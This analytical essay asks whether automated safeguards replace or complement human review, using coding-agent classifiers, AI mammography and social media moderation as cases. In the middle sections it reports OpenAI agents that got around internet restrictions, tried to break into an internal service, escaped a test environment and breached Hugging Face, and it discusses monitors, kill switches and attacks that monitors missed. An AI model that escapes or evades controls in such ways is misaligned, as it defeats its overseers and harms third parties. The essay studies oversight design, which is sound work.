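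The experiment is therefore the main evidence, and it shows convincingly that the classifier beats people clicking through a long series of prompts, but not that it would beat a well-designed human check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several alternatives to the bare "Allow this action?" prompt, which leaves users more or less guessing. Some tools explain why a command is risky. Others ask for approval of the plan instead of each step, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans.

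There is little research on which design works best. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), nobody had previously studied how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. Some companies have moved the human check to the end of the process. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight in auto mode, and people review the finished code in the morning. This review can catch faults in the code, but it happens too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

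### The user who gets control back

A user who gets control back after repeated blocks has not just clicked through fifty prompts, as the testers had, so they should be less tired of them, and an unexpected prompt may get more attention than a routine one. But the user may have been away for hours and have little idea what the agent has been doing.

Users also have reason to expect a false alarm. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's own systems. Approving the action is therefore probably right, and it is also the quickest way to resume work because it switches auto mode back on. A user who has approved ten actions without trouble will probably approve the next one without reading much.

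Some users do keep watching. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users, although they also let it do more without approval. But people decide when to interrupt, usually because they have noticed something, whereas the fallback sets the timing automatically.

The experiment doesn't show how well people do at this point, because its testers had been approving actions throughout. The vendor could test this by planting the dangerous command in the first prompt after a long stretch of auto mode. The best figure so far is the 17 percent that fresh testers managed, though they had at least been following the session. If no user is present, the blocked action does not go ahead, but the agent continues its other work.

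### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

The Swedish mammography trial is a harder test for the replacement view because the human checkers were skilled and took the job seriously. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems.

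Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under standard double reading. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 under double reading. That difference could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. The upper end of that range is just inside the 20 percent limit the researchers had set for calling the new system no worse.

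The detection rates overstate the benefit to patients a little. Combined with the interval cancers, they imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Later screening would probably have found some of the additional cancers, and some might never have caused trouble. Still, detection of invasive cancers also improved, and nothing in the results suggests that women were worse off.

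All this came with far less human checking. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader and that reading workload fell by 44.3 percent. Denmark's national programme cut reading by 33.5 percent after introducing AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. The results support replacing much of the second reading with AI, but both programmes still used radiologists, so the results don't show what would happen if nobody read the mammograms.

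Less reading also doesn't necessarily mean fewer radiologists, and the Swedish figure doesn't show what hospitals did with the time saved. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that replacing one of the two readers in Norway would save 3.3 person-years of work a year across all 16 of the country's breast centres. That is only 4.5 percent of the radiologists' total workload, because they spend most of their time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

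Even this saving would disappear if AI led radiologists to call back 5.5 percent of women for further tests instead of 3.2 percent, because the extra appointments would take 4.6 person-years. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a much smaller rise in Sweden, from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. On Hovda and colleagues' assumptions, a rise of that size would add about 0.4 person-years of work in Norway.

Norway is short of breast radiologists, so hospitals would probably keep them and have them spend the freed time on other patients. That would make screening unusually safe to automate, because the radiologists would still be there if the AI had to be switched off, and returning to double reading would take less than a twentieth of their time. Automation is riskier for the software company. Its reviewers only review, so it has no obvious reason to keep them once the filter does their work.

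The radiologists would get less practice, though. Norway's 95 screening radiologists read an average of about 5,200 mammograms a year, and this would fall to about 2,600. The Swedish trial was too short to show whether that is enough to maintain their skills. Its radiologists had learned the job before AI was introduced, and the trial measured their performance with the AI working.

### Human approval as cover

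A weak human check can do little good and also cause harm. Ben Green (2021), who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

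Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly rejects many claims. The rules require an official to sign off each decision, with two minutes per case. The software's mistakes still go through, but the agency can now say that a person approved every one. Without the signature, the agency would have to explain to critics why it trusted the software. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar point about the people who oversee automated decisions on Gmail accounts, who are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

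This supports the replacement view's premise but not its conclusion. Green does not propose simply removing people. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Anthropic's experiment is close to the kind of evidence Green asks for, because the company tested whether the human check worked before giving it up. But Anthropic also sells the product, and it commissioned the test, interpreted the results and made the decision. Organisations can switch auto mode off, which gives them some say. Green's standard would also apply to the new arrangement, including its fallback to a user who has stopped paying attention.

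### When one filter fails everywhere

The case for replacing human checks is weakest for rare failures that affect every user at once. Tired developers make mistakes independently of one another, but most Claude Code sessions use the same default model to check actions, so the same mistake can occur in all of them.

A rare, total failure barely changes a classifier's average detection rate. Suppose users face 1,000 dangerous commands a month. The classifier normally blocks 89 percent of them, but in one month out of a hundred it allows everything. Its average detection rate drops only to about 88 percent, even though 1,000 dangerous commands get through in the bad month instead of the usual 110.

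How much such a failure matters depends again on what the machine replaced. People who block 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would let 864 through every month, so the classifier's worst month is only slightly worse than their normal one. Suppose instead that a country let AI read all its mammograms alone, and the software silently passed every one as healthy. Two radiologists would have caught about 74 of every 100 cancers, and the software would catch none. The same kind of failure lowers detection by about 14 points in the first case and 74 in the second.

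It also matters whether anyone notices when the classifier fails. If Claude Code gets no verdict from the classifier, it blocks the action, so an ordinary breakdown stops work instead of letting a dangerous action through. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off remotely, after which new sessions start in manual mode. A failure is more worrying when the classifier keeps running and confidently approves actions it should block.

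Even weak human checking has some value against that. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 percent, which is a poor detection rate for any one user. But if 100 users independently judged the same harmful command, the chance that none would block it is only about 1 in 200. One user who reported it could alert Anthropic to a fault affecting everyone.

A shared classifier makes faults easier to fix, because one repair can reach every user. After the safety company Apollo Research found weaknesses in Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12 to 7 percent. Nobody could retrain all of Claude Code's users that quickly. But Anthropic has to learn about a fault before it can repair it, and the average detection rate doesn't measure the value of the first user to notice one. Attentive human reviewers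 in a few hundred sessions could provide much of that early warning if those sessions resembled the rest, and other users wouldn't have to read every prompt.

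## The case that backstops raise the need for people

Reviewers who watch a shared filter for faults would be doing a job that nobody needed before the filter existed. People who agree with Bainbridge expect automation to create such work often. If they are right, a better backstop makes an additional good reviewer more valuable, so an organisation that buys a better backstop should also spend more on people. Economists made a version of this argument about insurance more than fifty years ago.

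### How insurance can encourage prevention

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed that insurance replaces spending that makes a loss smaller, but can increase spending that makes a loss less likely.

Suppose a farmer has $100,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing $90,000 of it in a flood. Raised storage would cost $12,000 and save $20,000 of goods in a flood. A cautious farmer without insurance might well buy it, because it would leave $18,000 after a flood instead of $10,000. If the farmer can insure the whole loss at a fair price, the storage is no longer worth buying, because it lowers the premium by only $10,000, half the value of the goods it would save.

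Drainage is different, because insurance can make the farmer more willing to pay for it. Say it costs $8,000 and cuts the chance of a flood to 40 percent. Without insurance, the farmer might refuse to pay for it, since a flood that came anyway would leave only $2,000. With insurance, the drainage lowers the premium from $45,000 to $36,000, so the farmer is certain to end up $1,000 better off. This works only if the insurer inspects the drains and lowers the premium. Otherwise the premium stays at $45,000 and the farmer gets nothing back for the $8,000.

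A backstop prevents harm instead of paying for it, so it would normally compete with other kinds of prevention, as the software company's filter did with its reviewers. Ehrlich and Becker's result applies to backstops only if careful organisations pay less for relying on them. Software is rarely priced that way. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. That added cost is the same whether or not anyone checked the agents' tasks beforehand.

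The cost of being interrupted is a better candidate for the premium. According to OpenAI, in May 2026 it unintentionally gave one of its agents an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get internet access. Someone checking the tasks in advance could have caught the problem. If an attempted break-in halts the whole training run, the research team has a reason to pay for that checking. The team has much less reason if a filter quietly blocks the attempt and lets the run continue. Outsiders could also set a premium, such as insurers who audit staff skills before quoting a price.

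Even then, the money may go to engineers and machines. In September 2026, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company took the very expensive step of pausing all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by adding blocking controls at two independent layers. These controls may have been the best use of the money, but they don't increase the number of people who can spot a dangerous agent.

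### Someone has to answer the alarm

Monitors create work most directly by raising alarms that somebody has to judge. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks earlier, on June 27, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and found that the agents had turned an internal software store into a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

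This episode supports the case for better responders. The machine raised the alarm, and the people who answered it had the relevant facts but misjudged how serious they were. Some scanning is normal in a hacking test, so an automatic stop triggered by any scanning would have halted many harmless tests. Stopping that test might not have prevented the July break-in, since the agents later used a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

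OpenAI has since changed its response to alarms. Its monitors check the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

That rule makes stopping the default, so an undecided responder should no longer leave a dangerous run going. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers the page. Responders would then mainly keep harmless evaluations from being stopped, so the value of adding another responder would depend largely on how much computing time false alarms waste. A company with few false alarms would need few responders.

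OpenAI intends to go further. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A bill before Congress would require developers of especially powerful AI to keep the ability to suspend it or shut it down. The argument for autonomous shutdown is speed. OpenAI's account of the incident calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

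OpenAI's new monitors would have given a competent person plenty of time to act in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

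The September incident is better evidence for automation. The monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The partly automated shutdown had left people unsure whose job it was to act. OpenAI could fix that by training responders better or by making the automatic stop work.

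OpenAI has put considerable effort into the automatic stop. In November, it introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must consult before it can get output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a monitoring system can order a job to end, and that the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has given no figures on how often jobs are stopped this way or how many stops were false alarms.

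After a backstop halts a job, someone still has to find out what went wrong, fix it and decide when the job can restart. But this work is less urgent than answering an on-call alert, and a small team could do it during office hours.

### How many responders that takes

OpenAI has given a cost for the computing its monitoring uses, but apparently not for the people who answer the alerts. The best available clue to that cost comes from an earlier version of the system, which covered the company's internal coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that this version analysed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months, of which about 1,000 needed human review.

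If each review took three hours, the total would be 3,000 hours, or the work of three or four full-time employees. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes slightly more staff, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. OpenAI's monitors now cover much more activity, so the number of alerts has probably risen, but the staff needed to review them looks very small compared with tens of millions of sessions.

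Better monitoring can also reduce this work. A monitor that wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless sessions would produce about 1,000 false alarms in ten million sessions. If a second AI system investigates them and correctly clears nine in ten, people have about 100 left to judge. OpenAI's current design has several such stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes simple classifiers that screen most activity, an AI reviewer that examines what they flag, and an investigating agent that can reconstruct events and run code to test the evidence. The alarm argument is therefore strongest for a monitor that is good enough to deploy but prone to false alarms.

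A monitor also raises no alarm for the attacks it misses. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others. People who could find those 20 would be extremely valuable, but a manager who sets staffing by the number of alerts will not hire them.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

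A detector can also increase the need for people who repair what it finds. Suppose an AI company finds 5,000 security flaws in widely used software and reports them to its maintainers. A few months later, the maintainers have fixed 200 of them.

Repair could easily fall behind detection because it is slower. A machine can search many programs at once, but someone who knows the program then has to confirm that the flaw is real, change the code, and make sure the change breaks nothing else.

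Detectors and engineers are complements here. If a team can fix 50 flaws a month and receives 40 reports, another engineer adds almost nothing. If a better detector raises that to 400 reports, another engineer can work at full capacity while the backlog lasts. That engineer is now much more valuable, provided the extra flaws are worth fixing.

An automated detector that finds more software flaws creates more repair work, but it doesn't give the team money to hire someone to do it. If an outside company pays for the search, the extra work still falls on the software's maintainers, many of whom look after free software in their spare time. They can fix the worst flaws and let the rest pile up, which has no immediate consequences for them but leaves the software's users exposed. A company that runs the detector on its own code has a stronger reason to hire, because it suffers more of the harm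 from unfixed flaws. It could also have AI write the repairs, but then the shortage would be of people who can check them.

### The oversight gap

Even a monitor that raises few alarms can add to people's work if it makes an organisation comfortable using AI more widely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that help account for this. The paper is about AI systems that carry out AI research, but its terms apply more generally. Oversight demand is how much oversight an activity needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much actually takes place.

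Capacity does not reduce the gap unless the organisation uses it. A company may employ enough experts to check its AI systems and still skip the checks because of expense or negligence.

Automating AI research affects both the demand for human oversight and the supply of it. AI systems can produce more experiments and code than human researchers can, and faster progress can make each decision more consequential, both of which raise demand. AI systems may also make fewer mistakes than people, which lowers demand. Automating routine tasks increases supply by giving human researchers more time for oversight, and AI agents leave detailed records that are easy to audit. But a company may respond by employing fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code they need to find errors. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may spend any time they save on making AI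 more capable, which increases demand.

A rough calculation for the software company shows how these effects could combine. Suppose its forty reviewers together read 100,000 code changes a year at half an hour each, which takes 50,000 hours. The company installs the filter, and its programmers submit 25 percent more changes, the increase Anthropic found among business customers who adopted its classifier. Reading all 125,000 would take 62,500 hours.

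But the filter lets reviewers skip some changes. If they can safely skip a fifth, the workload returns to 50,000 hours. If they can skip half, it falls to 31,250 hours, enough for 25 reviewers. Wider use therefore raises the need for people only when it adds more work than the filter removes. The remaining half may be harder to review, as Bainbridge would expect. If those changes take an hour each instead of half an hour, the workload returns to 62,500 hours and the company needs 50 reviewers.

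The gap can widen even when the need for people falls. If the company needs 25 reviewers but keeps only 20, it goes from having no shortfall to being short by 6,250 hours a year. Hours are a crude measure because people disagree about how much oversight an activity needs, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand instead of its absolute level.

They recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what permissions AI systems have. They also want companies to look back at how well their oversight worked. They expect this to take the most effort of the measures they propose for this purpose, but it is also the most informative, because a company could log thousands of hours of review without learning whether the reviewers caught anything.

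### Competing for people who want to learn

A company might keep its people skilled for reasons unrelated to oversight. Singh and colleagues model a firm that can route work through an employee even when AI would do it better, which they call engagement. Engagement lowers output now but builds skill for later.

They distinguish between improvements in an AI system's capability and in its reliability. Capability is how good the system's work is when it functions, so a filter becomes more capable if it catches 95 errors in 100 instead of 90. Reliability is how often the system functions, so the filter becomes more reliable if it breaks down once a year instead of once a month.

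A more reliable backstop makes the firm less likely to need an employee as a fallback, which is a reason to invest less in employees. But employees also learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. Their engagement can be highest between the extremes because a system that never fails gives them nothing to stay ready for, and one that fails constantly is barely worth using. Making a poor backstop more reliable could therefore raise investment in people, which supports the case for complements. But the backstops that worry people most almost never fail, so they are probably already past the point where engagement peaks.

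Competition for staff adds another motive. Many firms have fixed pay bands and can't outbid each other, so they compete on what employees can learn on the job. If two companies pay reviewers the same salary, but one has them investigate difficult changes while the other has them approve whatever the filter passes, reviewers who care about their careers will prefer the first. This gives both companies a reason to offer better work. In the model, more capable AI strengthens this motive, because employees have more to learn when the AI's work is further ahead of their own.

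But the firm may not invest in the employees who most need it. If it only wants a fallback, it concentrates on the least skilled, who have the most room to improve and cost the least to train to a useful standard. If it is competing for staff, it can shift towards people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because they gain the most in the labour market from learning more. A reviewing team could then end up with a few excellent members and many who could not take over in an emergency.

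Mobility can also reduce training. Becker pointed out in 1962 that an employer has little reason to pay for skills that a worker can take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues prove that this effect dominates when workers respond only weakly to differences in what jobs teach. Even when two firms are identical, one may train people and the other hire the workers it trained.

How strongly workers respond probably depends on how many other jobs they can get. The skills they want may also differ from the ones oversight needs. A programmer might leave a company to learn to build AI systems, but few would leave to get better at spotting a particular filter's mistakes.

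### What managers value and whom they expect to hire

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers in mid-2026 at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy (which includes software and professional services). They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardised and clearly structured, and others that it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

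Managers who read about complex work rated human oversight of the AI's output as more important, by 0.15 points on average, and were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The first difference is equivalent to 15 in every 100 managers raising their rating by one point. Managers were assigned at random, so it is reasonable to attribute both differences to the kind of work described.

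This fits the idea that people matter more once AI has taken the simple tasks, but the effect on oversight is small, and people can rate something as important without spending money on it. The experiment also varied the task, not the quality of an automated check. A closer test would describe the same task to every manager, tell half of them that a reliable filter was in place, and ask how many hours of human review they would fund.

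The managers' hiring plans are less encouraging. Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers how AI would affect their firms' recruitment over the next two years. The researchers had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced staff, partly to supervise AI. Instead, managers expected to hire fewer people at both experienced and junior levels, with the larger fall among juniors. These are forecasts, and a firm could hire fewer people while having its existing staff spend more time on oversight.

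That would be harder to sustain as those people retire. Rost and Stephany point out that juniors have traditionally built their expertise on the standardised tasks that managers are most willing to give to AI. A firm that stops hiring juniors for those tasks saves money immediately, but may not notice a shortage of experienced overseers until it tries to recruit one and finds that other firms stopped hiring juniors too.

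## What happened to moderators when filters took over

Headcounts taken after a filter is introduced are stronger evidence than managers' forecasts, and social media companies can supply them. These companies added automatic filters to help the people who review posts, and on some platforms the filters now make most of the decisions. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires the largest platforms to publish reports at least every six months on the qualifications and languages of their human moderators and the error rates of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

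### TikTok's shrinking team

In its first EU report, TikTok (2023) counted more than 6,000 content moderators. The number held steady for about a year and then fell sharply.

| Period | Moderators | EU users | Moderators per million users | Removals made automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 136 million | 46 | 62% of videos |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 150 million | 42 | 80% of videos |
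| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | 159 million | 37 | – |
| First half of 2025 | about 4,500 | 169 million | 27 | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 21 | 93.8% of all content |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 | 94.1% of all content |

The first two headcounts come from *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024), and the later ones from the trade site Social Media Today. It reported a 26 percent fall between September 2023 and the first half of 2025, which implies that about 4,500 moderators remained. For the first half of 2026, it reported 3,738 moderators, 64 more than in the previous half-year. The automation figures for 2023 and 2024 come from TikTok's *Publishing our third transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2024).

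Over the two years to mid-2026, the number of TikTok moderators fell by 41 percent while its EU users rose by 26 percent, so the number of moderators per million users more than halved. The latest report shows 64 more moderators, but that increase did not keep pace with user growth.

Since July 2025, every platform has had to use a common reporting template. TikTok's total for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, according to Global Dating Insights. Removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million. If people still handled a fifth of everything except comments, as they had in 2024, and filters handled about 98 percent of the comments, the automated share would have reached 93.8 percent. The rise from 80 to 94 percent may therefore come more from counting comments than from further automation of video.

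The template also affects the headcount. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study, explains that platforms must now count moderators for a language only if they have at least an upper-intermediate command of it. That could explain some of the drop in late 2025, but not the earlier fall from 6,354 to about 4,500, which was roughly 70 percent of the total decline.

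Human reviewers can also have at least as much work as before when their share of removals falls. They were involved in a fifth of the 22 million removals in the first half of 2024, or about 4.4 million, and in 5.9 percent of removals in the first half of 2026, or about 6.1 million. Many of the removals they reviewed in 2026 were probably comments, which take seconds to read, but a much smaller team seems to have taken part in more removals than before.

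### Better filters, or some other reason to cut

The automated share of video removals rose from 62 to 80 percent before the number of moderators started to fall. That order is consistent with filters replacing moderators, if managers waited to cut staff until they saw that the filters worked. But a company that wanted to save money for other reasons might have waited too, since it could hardly have dismissed so many people while it still depended on them.

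TikTok's total safety spending is evidence against simple cost-cutting, which should have shrunk the safety budget along with the EU team. In April 2024, TikTok announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year (*Publishing our second transparency report on content moderation in Europe*, 2024). In a letter to British MPs, it put the 2025 figure at $2 billion (TikTok, 2026). But both figures are worldwide and heavily rounded, so savings of hundreds of millions of dollars could go unseen.

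TikTok may also have moved some of the work to cheaper workers. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reported that TikTok planned to close its 150-person Berlin team and give the work to contract workers as well as AI. If it did, counting the 150 lost jobs would overstate the loss of human review. The EU headcount is less prone to this problem because TikTok describes it as the number of people who moderate content in EU languages, wherever they are based. Moving a German speaker's job from Berlin to a contractor abroad should not change the count, provided TikTok includes contractors.

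In 2025, TikTok planned 439 redundancies in its London trust and safety team, shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. A wish to avoid the union could explain that timing, but it poorly explains the decline across the EU, which started in 2024 and affected languages that few people in London would have moderated. Further cuts followed in Dublin in July 2026, just after the period covered by the latest headcount.

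The moderators blamed automation. At a protest in Berlin, they held a banner reading "we trained your machines, pay us what we deserve", according to AFP's *TikTok Germany moderators raise alarm over layoff plans* (2025). Reviewers become more valuable while a filter is learning from their decisions, then less valuable once it can reproduce their judgment.

Better filters are the most likely reason TikTok could cut so many moderators. The evidence is much weaker on whether the company would have kept them if money, location and labour relations had not also been reasons to let them go.

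### Meta kept its reviewers until AI could do their job

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran powerful filters for years without reporting any fall in staff. According to INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, Meta's February 2025 reports show that AI alone carried out 72 percent of hate-speech removals on Facebook and 89 percent on Instagram. Social Media Today found that Meta still reported a worldwide moderation team of 40,000 in the first half of 2025, the same as in 2023.

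Meta cut moderators as it moved their work to large language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Meta has given these models roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and wants to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Most of the layoffs have been among external contractors. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reported in August 2026 that Meta had about 5,900 EU moderators, down 23 percent from about 7,700 in March.

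The difference probably comes from which part of the job the software took over. Older filters removed obvious violations and left the doubtful ones to people. A language model can classify the doubtful ones too, so it does the same work as the reviewers and becomes the main safeguard.

Meta also loosened its content policies at the start of 2025, and the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74 percent during the year. A company that enforces fewer rules needs fewer reviewers even if its technology stays the same. Because the looser rules and the language models arrived so close together, nobody outside Meta can say how much of the 23 percent fall each caused.

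Meta denies that it made the change to save money, though the Financial Times expects savings of billions of dollars a year. The company cites tests in which its models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more violations. If those results hold in everyday use, they support the view that weak human checks should be replaced.

Meta's percentages are only relative to its reviewers, though. If reviewers caught 60 of every 100 violations, a 10 percent improvement would mean the models catch 66 and miss 34. If reviewers caught 90, the models would catch 99. The test results also depend on who decided which answers were correct. One Meta insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

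Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. When slang changes or a new kind of scam appears, people have to make new decisions for the models to learn from. A small expert team could do this, but the company would have to decide to keep one.

### Comparing languages that got filters at different times

The most convincing test would compare teams that received the same filter at different dates. Suppose a platform has 100 Polish and 100 Czech moderators, and introduces a filter in Polish a year before it does in Czech. At the end of that year, it has 60 Polish moderators and 85 Czech ones. A tighter budget, looser policies or a union dispute would affect both teams, so these could explain the 15 lost Czech jobs and 15 of the 40 lost Polish jobs. The filter would probably have caused the other 25 Polish losses. The comparison would be misleading if the platform had started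 with Polish because it already planned to shrink that team.

Researchers can't compare moderator numbers before and after a language got a new filter, because platforms publish the number of moderators for each language but not the date each filter was introduced. The EU also keeps a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision, but its records do not include the language of the post. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million of these records from eight platforms. They found that automated decisions were faster and more likely to apply uniformly across the EU, while manual ones were slower and more often limited to particular countries. Their results do not cover staffing.

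*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator headcounts with the volume of posts in each language. But it averages the headcounts from 2023 and 2024, which removes the changes over time needed to test cause and effect.

If TikTok published how many reviewers worked on each type of content, researchers could also check whether the teams shrank most where automation grew fastest. Between 2023 and the first half of 2025, TikTok's automated detection rose from 49 to 90 percent for violations involving mental and behavioural health, and from 38 to 77 percent for those involving young people's safety.

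One small piece of evidence suggests the opposite. In the first half of 2024, TikTok cut its English, French and German moderators but added people who work on content in no particular language. This content includes images, and a filter can recognise nudity without translation. If filters had been displacing the easiest work, these reviewers would probably have been cut first.

The Danish study shows how much freedom companies have in deciding how many moderators to employ. Between 2023 and late 2025, TikTok went from 27 Danish-speaking moderators to 11, while Snapchat went from 15 to 56 and YouTube from 18 to 24. Meta had 25 at both dates. All four companies could buy or build good filters, but only TikTok ended up with fewer Danish speakers. According to the study, though, few platforms disclose whether their moderators work full time, so 56 people at one company could do less reviewing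 than 24 at another.

X's records are too unreliable for a useful comparison. Its worldwide moderation team had 2,294 people in 2023, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million database records from the second half of 2025 and found that X had marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it had made them almost instantly. Taken at face value, those records would suggest that X barely uses automation.

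All eight platforms in that study had faults in their data. In TikTok's case, 91 percent of database records are fully automated, close to the 93.8 percent in its own report. The gap in volume is much larger. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contains 169 million.

### What MPs asked for and what they got

Removal figures do not measure how much harmful material remains on a platform. In March 2026, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned four technology companies (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked each company whether its platform had more or less misinformation than a year earlier. The companies mostly talked about how much they removed. Onwurah told Meta's representative, "I am asking how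 much is actually on your platform".

TikTok's representative, Alistair Law, offered to check. Two weeks later he wrote to the committee that TikTok had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. The increase could mean that TikTok had more misinformation or that it had become better at finding it. It is not possible to tell which from the letter, so Onwurah's question remained unanswered.

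The letter also reported that violating videos had fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of all published videos. This percentage counts only the violations that TikTok found and removed, so it isn't the figure MPs wanted. It would also fall if a filter missed more violations. Removals rose by 15 percent, but the percentage fell because the number of published videos grew much faster.

The share of TikTok's removed videos that nobody had watched rose from 80.1 to 93 percent, which is better evidence of progress. That means about 12 million removed videos had reached at least one viewer, down from about 30 million a year earlier. Faster removal protects people even if the amount of bad material stays the same, and human reviewers could hardly have matched that speed.

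The letter gave no number of moderators and did not divide its $2 billion figure for safety between staff and automated systems, so MPs could not use it to judge whether the loss of staff had made any difference. The most useful evidence would come from regular checks of a random sample of videos that people had watched, done by reviewers who did not know what the filter had decided. The share that broke the rules would show how much was getting past both the filter and the moderators.

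### Whether moderation got worse

TikTok's published accuracy seems to have fallen along with its staff. TikTok reported that 99.2 percent of automated decisions were correct in the first half of 2025 (*Our fifth transparency report on content moderation in Europe*, 2025) and 97.6 percent in the following half-year. Taken at face value, the error rate tripled, from 0.8 to 2.4 percent.

The two numbers probably measure different things. In the new common template, TikTok's precision, the share of posts flagged by the filter that broke the rules, is 97.6 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 91.8 percent. The earlier reports don't use these definitions, so a change of measure could easily explain the apparent decline.

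Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because nearly all posts are harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right about nearly all of them. Facebook reports an accuracy that rounds to 100 percent but a detection rate of only 52 percent. YouTube reports 98.9 percent accuracy for users' posts and a detection rate of 0.15 percent, which is so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting.

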